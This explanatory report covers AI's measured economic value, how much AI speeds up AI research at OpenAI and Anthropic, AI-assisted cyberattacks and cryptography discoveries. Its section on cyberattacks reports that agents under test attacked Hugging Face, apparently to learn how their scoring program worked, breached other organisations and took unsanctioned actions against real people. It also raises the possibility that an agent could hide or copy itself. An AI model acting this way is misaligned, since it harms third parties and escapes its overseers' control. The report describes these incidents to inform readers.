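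Spending is better evidence of value because buyers give up money. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests were extra and cost roughly $60 each. METR paid its developers between $50 and $150 an hour, so the tool would pay for itself if an extra pull request was worth about an hour of a developer's time, not counting the cost of reviewing the extra code.

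Spending like this is why AI companies' revenue is growing so fast. Revenue doesn't measure how much buyers benefit, though it is hard to believe that so many would keep paying for something useless. Companies pay for the text a model writes whether or not it ends up in a product, and this company's spending per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. Some companies buy AI because an executive has ordered staff to use it or because competitors have it. Buyers can also be wrong about the benefit, as the developers in Becker's study were.

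Revenue can also understate the benefit, because when several companies sell similar models, competition keeps prices down and buyers get most of the gain. For example, a model that saves a company $1,000 might earn its developer only $20.

### Late gains or small gains

Optimists can point to the history of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow noted that companies were investing heavily in information technology but productivity statistics had hardly moved. In a study of one company's use of AI, He and colleagues cite research showing that the investments of the 1970s to 1990s paid off only when companies also reorganised work, built new skills and let lower-level employees make more decisions. The company they studied followed a similar path much faster. Its developers' output rose slightly at first and doubled after they had used AI for about nine months.

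That company was close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The historical argument also relies on a technology that eventually succeeded. A disappointing technology would look the same in its first few years, so the lack of a visible payoff to date isn't evidence that a large one is coming.

Pessimists argue that the gains will stay small because AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a job. Demirer and colleagues cite work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones on why large savings on individual tasks may add little to total output. Demirer and colleagues' results partly support this. Code completion raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside the developer raised them by another 20%, and these two gains account for the whole combined effect. Agents that work alone added many commits but apparently almost no releases, although they were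 still new at the time.

In software, I think a delay is the more likely explanation, because the main bottleneck is checking code and AI can do some of the checking. The company had already automated much of its review. If the automated reviewers catch most serious flaws, its gain is real and other companies can copy it. If they don't, the company has postponed some of the work and will have to fix the flaws later. In jobs where a person has to meet a client or take legal responsibility, the bottleneck may last much longer.

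The data are also older than the best models. The company's records end in April 2026, and Demirer and colleagues published in May, months before GPT-6 Astra came out. If a company adopted Astra in September and improved at the same pace as the one He and colleagues studied, it would not double its code output until the summer of 2027, and its customers might not notice until later.

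## How much AI speeds up AI development: company data

AI companies use their own models more heavily than most customers do, and they use them to build the next models faster. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish detailed figures on this. Agents were clearly doing a large and growing share of the work, and Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. How much of that doubling came from AI is much less certain, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence.

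### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A company can report the share of its code that AI writes, the share of research tasks that AI completes alone, how much faster its researchers work with AI, or how much faster its models improve with AI's help. AI can write a very high share of a company's code while barely speeding up the improvement of its models.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. Suppose that writing code used to take 30% of researchers' time, that AI now writes 80% of it, and that checking the AI's code takes half as long as writing it would have. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70 hours for everything else, 6 for the code people still write and 12 for checking:

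100 / (70 + 6 + 12) ≈ 1.14

Researchers are therefore 14% faster. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which AI-written code does not supply. If research labour L and experiment compute C matter equally, the pace of progress is proportional to √(L × C). With compute unchanged, the pace rises by a factor of:

√1.14 ≈ 1.07

In this example, AI writes 80% of the code and speeds up progress by 7%. The inputs are illustrative, and the gain would be much larger if AI also helped with planning and analysis. But under the same formula, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace of progress without more compute.

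Agents' working time can also be confused with their output. In September, OpenAI said that its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for each workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported this as more than three days of research output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure adds up the hours each agent runs, even when agents work in parallel, so 3.1 workdays means 24.8 agent-hours. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total.

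### What OpenAI measured

According to OpenAI, agents' unaided success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely by type of work. The table includes two figures from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

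| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which may be very different from the tasks they kept. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Such changes could overstate the improvement if researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more suitable jobs, or understate it if researchers come to trust agents and give them harder ones.

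An AI system also graded the tasks, at least in OpenAI's September analysis. It estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was unclear. If a fifth of all cases were unclear and all of those were actually failures, a reported success rate of 46% would fall to 37%. The September analysis also counted tasks as successes when a person had stepped in, which happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated its method for November.

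Agents' running time grew much faster than their success rate, rising from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day between May and October. By October, the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used $23,000 or more. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown considerably too.

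OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents make each person worth about 1.7. By the formula above, progress would then be 29% faster. This is a rough estimate because the question was hypothetical, and developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

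Staff also said who had contributed the main ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

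None of this appears as a large jump in OpenAI's overall progress. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI puts the growth of the frontier at 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small, and the two series are not strictly comparable. But heavy use of agents began only in the summer of 2026, and a new method takes months to reach a finished model, so most of the effect may not have shown up yet.

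### Claude's share and the self-improvement thresholds

Anthropic publishes a different number, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The trend may still be right, but AI judges can score work far too highly, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did.

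Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the trend in a post quoted by thezvi. He projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for this projection. The first quarter of the work was presumably the easiest to hand over, and OpenAI's figures show how much harder some kinds of task are than others.

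Companies also set thresholds at which AI's contribution to AI development calls for stronger precautions. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level. The cheaper Sol did not reach it. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High meant roughly that a model helped each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with what researchers had in 2024. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest model than such an engineer together with a 2024 model. The next level, Critical, concerned the pace of progress, and one way to reach it was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

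OpenAI also relied on five tests, which thezvi quotes from Astra's documentation. The model had to diagnose why real research experiments had failed, write fast kernels for an OpenAI chip, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. The tests are good evidence that Astra can do much of a research engineer's work, but because all five have clear targets, they provide little evidence about its ability to choose what to research.

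Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

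### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, headcount, code statistics, spending on agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They also worked closely with the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the speed-up. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

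The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

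The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the trend, and METR's judgement of the real pace allowed for a wider range. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed. METR was less sure how much the acceleration extended to tasks that are harder to specify.

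METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is below Anthropic's factor of two, but well within the uncertainty. The old pace already included some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold.

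People at Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mostly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

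Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those with the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's productivity can rise more than the whole company's. It had made similar objections in May to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report (METR (2026)). Under the formula above, a 12-fold rise in researchers' productivity would make progress about 3.5 times as fast (√12), which is above METR's plausible range. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or computing power and other bottlenecks limit progress more than the formula assumes.

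METR looked for such bottlenecks and found no significant ones that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR itself says. METR adds that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

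The result surprised people who had reason to be well informed. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result evidently does not just reflect the team's expectations. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Spending, catching up and a single jump

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the same acceleration, as Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. That leaves open how much came from AI. A company that hires more researchers, buys more data and runs more experiments should progress faster even if its AI tools stay the same.

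METR's finding on training compute resolves only part of this, because a company can keep its training compute growing at a steady rate while spending far more on staff, data or experiments. METR had figures for several of these and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but the public cannot see how it separated AI's effect from theirs. METR also says it may have given non-AI factors too little weight.

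The two explanations also overlap. When a researcher's agents cost thousands of dollars a day, that money is both an input to research and a use of AI. An analysis that counts it as spending will attribute less of the acceleration to AI, even though the company would not have spent the money if the agents were not useful.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. It used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, but by November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had about the same score. A company that is behind can temporarily improve faster by copying known methods and buying equipment its rivals already have. METR concedes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look faster.

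A third possibility is that one model made much of the difference. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a single large jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but not against a jump followed by faster growth. There are too few models to distinguish well between that pattern and steady growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from building a much larger model may not happen again, while the gains from a faster pace would keep accumulating.

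### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

Naam's own objection concerns how long agents can work reliably. From the companies' records of real tasks, he estimates that AI has an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a correction for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, which puts OpenAI's at almost nine hours.

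A simple calculation from OpenAI's published rates gives a similar result. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two groups of tasks, METR's curve goes through both success rates with these horizons:

| Month (2026) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2 hours 15 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are rough because they extend a curve through two points to much shorter tasks, but they suggest why the evidence can look contradictory. Over seven months, the 80% horizon hardly grew, while the 50% horizon grew more than 2.5-fold. That is a doubling every five months, fairly close to the pace of the benchmarks. Naam also finds that growth at the 80% level between June and October was far slower than forecasters had predicted.

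Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while continuing to fail at some short ones. Many of those failures may come from problems other than difficulty, such as a researcher leaving out something the agent needed to know or changing the request halfway through. Benchmark designers remove such problems from their tasks, so Naam is right that benchmarks make agents look more reliable than they are at work.

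The gap also depends on the success rate. At 50%, the benchmark horizon is about a working week, roughly 18 times the 2.25 hours in the table. The difference between newcomers' and insiders' working times could just about explain an 18-fold gap, but not a 33-fold or 41-fold one.

Naam's data are strong evidence against forecasts that agents will soon run research by themselves, because an unattended agent has to be reliable. They are much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because a researcher who checks on several agents every 15 minutes can still get far more done than before, and METR found that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance. Both findings could therefore be right, with AI making Anthropic's progress nearly twice as fast while still being unable to do most half-day tasks alone.

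### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful data would be the monthly inputs that Anthropic redacted, including headcount, experiment compute and spending on agents. If the acceleration closely followed the inputs other than AI, that would strongly support Imas and Garicano's explanation. In November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

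A measure that does not depend on chosen tasks would help too. OpenAI has begun to publish the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For a text of N tokens, it is:

−(1/N) × Σ ln p(each token, given the text before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower result means better prediction. By this measure, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. The measure also misses everything a model learns after pretraining. If OpenAI also published the compute used for each model, outsiders could tell how much of the recent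 improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

Even that would not show whether AI had found the better methods. The most direct test would be to withhold the newest model from some research teams, chosen at random, and compare their results after a few months. The answers to OpenAI's survey suggest this would slow those teams considerably, as staff said they would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than lose the model.

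Public scores will also provide a free test of whether Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic is gaining about 29 index points a year on METR's trend, according to dprkay, compared with 16.4 for OpenAI. If the two scales are comparable and both trends continue, Anthropic should be about six points ahead by the middle of 2027. If it was only catching up, its growth should slow to about OpenAI's pace. A deliberate slowdown at either company would spoil the comparison, and both have said that they want the industry to slow down.

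## Cyberattacks and security discoveries in the real world

Unlike AISI's simulated networks, real networks have staff who may notice an intruder and data worth stealing. Since late 2025, people have used AI agents to break into companies and government systems, and agents being tested have broken into real organisations outside the test. Attackers got some valuable data, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used AI to gain a lot of money or lasting control.

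Most accounts of these incidents come from parties with something to gain. A dramatic story may make an AI company's model look powerful, and security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. Victims often keep quiet, and a count of reported break-ins doesn't give the attackers' success rate, since ten break-ins could come from 20 attempted targets or 20,000.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

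In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. The group got into only a few of its targets, no more than four according to press reports.

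Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. If that share refers to working hours, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets as before. If it instead counts actions, the AI's share would be very high even if people did the hardest part, because an agent can send thousands of requests while a person makes one decision.

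Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results.

Critics mostly disputed how new and how autonomous the campaign was, rather than whether it happened. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Without those traces, outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90%. Beaumont also pointed out that the attackers had relied on common open-source tools, which existing defences should detect.

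### Cases since then

Amazon described a better-documented case in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers got in by looking for internet-reachable devices with weak passwords, not by finding new flaws.

This case is unusual because Amazon found the attackers' notes, which recorded failures as well as successes. When the attackers faced an up-to-date or well-protected network, they usually gave up and moved on to an easier one. Amazon judged that their skills were limited and that AI had mainly let them work on a larger scale. This fits the view of Peter Haigh of the NCSC that many organisations are easier targets than AISI's hardest range. The case is weak evidence about late 2026, because the attackers' models were several generations older than GPT-6.2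 Astra.

The same month, the Israeli company Gambit Security said that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including records on some 195 million taxpayers. Some of those bodies denied that anyone had broken in.

Police evidently expect more of these cases. The FBI has launched an effort called Countershift against AI-assisted attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

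### Intrusions by agents under test

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. These agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The incident is stronger evidence of ability than a result on a cyber range, because the target was a real technology company. But it was a single target, and the agents had the computing budget of one of the world's richest AI companies.

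On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that the company had set up wrongly. The earliest breach was in April, three to four months before the disclosure. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July, when it noticed unusual amounts of data leaving its systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI thinks no real harm resulted.

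Because AISI ran the test, it knows how many runs had no such incident, which nobody knows for criminal attacks. But the 8% rate applies only to very unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, turned off the filters that block malicious behaviour and set nearly impossible tasks. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet, and it did not monitor the runs live. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real. The agents' actions apparently achieved little, so the incident is better evidence of their persistence than of their ability to attack.

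### Flaws in live software

The same skills help defenders, who can find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone exploits them. The best test of a claimed discovery is whether the people who maintain the software confirm it and issue a fix.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a security model available only to approved customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS. It is unclear how many of these Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has confirmed or fixed. Mozilla has fixed flaws found with two earlier models. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws that Mozilla confirmed, 14 of them high-severity, and Mozilla fixed most of them in its next release. In April, Mozilla said that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that it had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

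Firefox had already been through at least two AI searches when GPT-6 Cyber found 81 apparent flaws. If Mozilla confirms most of them, either newer models can find flaws that older ones miss or programmers are adding new flaws quickly. Neither explanation would suggest that Firefox will soon run out of flaws to find, even though professionals have studied it for two decades.

To use a flaw, an attacker needs a working exploit. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for the flaws the model had found in Firefox. Only two of several hundred attempts worked, and only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed. Later models are much better at writing exploits, as their test scores show, and Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

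Poor reports can also waste the time of the people who have to read them. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless ones, many written with AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Mozilla's experience was much better, probably because experts at an AI company had tested the findings first.

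### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

At the end of November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method that depends on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a huge number. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces the rumours partly to a comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which he later struck through, and to a post that Elon Musk said matched what he had heard. Two separate sets of announcements followed within three days, and many people confused them with each other.

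The first came from Anthropic, which on 30 November published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The US government chose these two standards to protect data from future quantum computers, which could break RSA. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that attacks lattice problems faster than any known method, but only for keys far larger than those in use. Anthropic credits unreleased Claude models with the results, which it says make it "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

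An attack can be faster in theory and useless in practice if its cost starts high and grows slowly. Suppose that the best known attack on a key of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^(50√n). These formulas are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Key size n | Known attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,131 steps |
| 40,000 | 2^10,000 | 2^10,000 |
| 160,000 | 2^40,000 | 2^20,000 |

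The new attack is better only for keys above 40,000, where neither attack is remotely possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that weekend, called the computation needed to attack the real standards "galactic". One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, says that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the standards (ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

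The result still matters to cryptographers because attacks tend to improve, and the group expects this one to improve soon. In July, Anthropic had already disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, that it found with Mythos Preview, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

The second set of announcements began on 2 December with a joint statement from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies said that American AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA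 flag SI risks to cryptography*.

The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies then endorsed the guidance (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The companies did not mention AI or any discovery in their short statement, which is reproduced in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*.

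On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed a second discovery, separate from Anthropic's papers. He called it "new" and "valid" and said that it concerned other algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

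| | Anthropic's papers | The undisclosed discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms affected | ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Others in current use, unnamed |
| Role of AI | Anthropic credits Claude | Implied by the US agencies |
| Quantum computer needed | Yes | Unknown |
| Public evidence | Four papers | None |
| Immediate threat | No | No, according to the agencies |

AI probably contributed to the undisclosed discovery. The joint statement is about what the newest models can do in cryptography, and it says that their "problem-solving capabilities have real implications" for digital security. But Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) quotes no official as saying that a model made the discovery, only that AI companies disclosed it. These companies also employ cryptographers, who could have made it themselves.

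Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, suggests three explanations. Somebody may have found a better attack that runs on ordinary computers, which would be fairly serious if it were efficient. There may instead be a better attack for quantum computers, or a better way to correct their errors, and either could reduce the size of the quantum computer needed to break today's encryption. He says that no public evidence favours one explanation over the others.

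A few hints suggest that the discovery doesn't make RSA easy to break. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to use it. The NSA's guidance suggests that RSA with 3,072-bit keys may serve as a temporary measure on systems that can't yet be upgraded, which would be strange advice if RSA had become easy to break. The timing of the guidance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security purchases was due to take effect on 1 January anyway (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Experts told Geller that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

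OpenAI takes seriously the possibility that its AI could help break cryptography. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solution might do so, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. This precaution is sensible whether or not OpenAI's models have found anything.

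### What attackers and agents gained

The best public evidence of an attempt to make money predates the espionage campaign. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. How much the victims paid is unknown. The attackers in Amazon's case also wanted money, but Amazon did not report that they got any.

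Attackers gained more in data. If Gambit's account is right, the records stolen in Mexico alone covered more people than live in the country, presumably because some were old or duplicated. The spies of 2025 also took private data, and Anthropic said that Claude had created backdoors so they could return. They probably did not keep this access for long at the organisations Anthropic warned, though victims can miss a backdoor.

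The agents under test gained even less that would be useful to them. They had access to real systems for a time, but there is no public evidence that they kept money or control of any organisation. The operators could also shut them down once they knew what was happening. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to find out, and an agent trying to stay hidden or copy itself could have used that week to do so.

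A practical attack on encryption would give its owner a more lasting advantage and be much harder to notice, because decrypting copied messages leaves no trace on the victim's network. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. About 70% of British internet traffic now has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, but that doesn't help with data spies copied before the change.

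## Why contest wins brought little automation

By late 2026, AI systems could prove theorems that had defeated specialists and take over well-protected simulated networks. But they failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch would have required changes before accepting their work on its staff's tasks. Researchers have offered several explanations, some implying that automation is only delayed and others that AI could stay weak at certain kinds of work for a long time.

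### An uneven profile

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues on how AI affects professionals' work. The study circulated as a working paper in 2023, and a journal published it in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026). O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, thinks the phrase probably inspired the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2024 term "jagged intelligence".

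*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this unevenness. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across the full range of mental abilities. It scores AI systems out of 10 on each of ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
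|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Recall from long-term memory | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but no points for memory storage (such as remembering yesterday's conversation), visual reasoning or avoiding made-up facts. The total score weights every ability equally, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend looking at the whole profile instead. An AI with a total of 90 but a zero for memory storage would still be badly impaired.

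They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work before each step. This works for a while, but it is expensive and fails on jobs that require knowledge built up over weeks.

### Why scores still rise together

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

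Models' scores on different tests can be strongly correlated even if their abilities are uneven compared with people's, because the correlation compares models only with one another. For example, if three models score 30%, 60% and 90% on a mathematics test, and 3%, 6% and 9% on a test of using a computer screen, both tests rank them in the same order and the rank correlation is 1. But if an ordinary person scores 40% on the first test and 90% on the second, the best model is far better than that person at mathematics and far worse at using a screen.

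Some of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single factor accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and discusses two possible reasons that would produce much the same scores. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may work on many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all.

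A second, weaker factor slightly supports the idea that these skills are unrelated. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

### What had levelled out

Several of GPT-5's weaknesses had shrunk by November 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with OpenAI's context-management software and 70.3% without it (thezvi), so memory was probably still a weakness without that software. Todd had expected harnesses to help most with memory in *Do we already have AGI?*.

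Agents had also become better at using computers. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho asked two agents to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. One tried to copy the text by scrolling and reading it screenshot by screenshot. The other transferred the main text but made up the footnotes (Epoch AI). By November, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 82% on a test of using web browsers, though that test may not include tasks as awkward as transferring Ho's footnotes.

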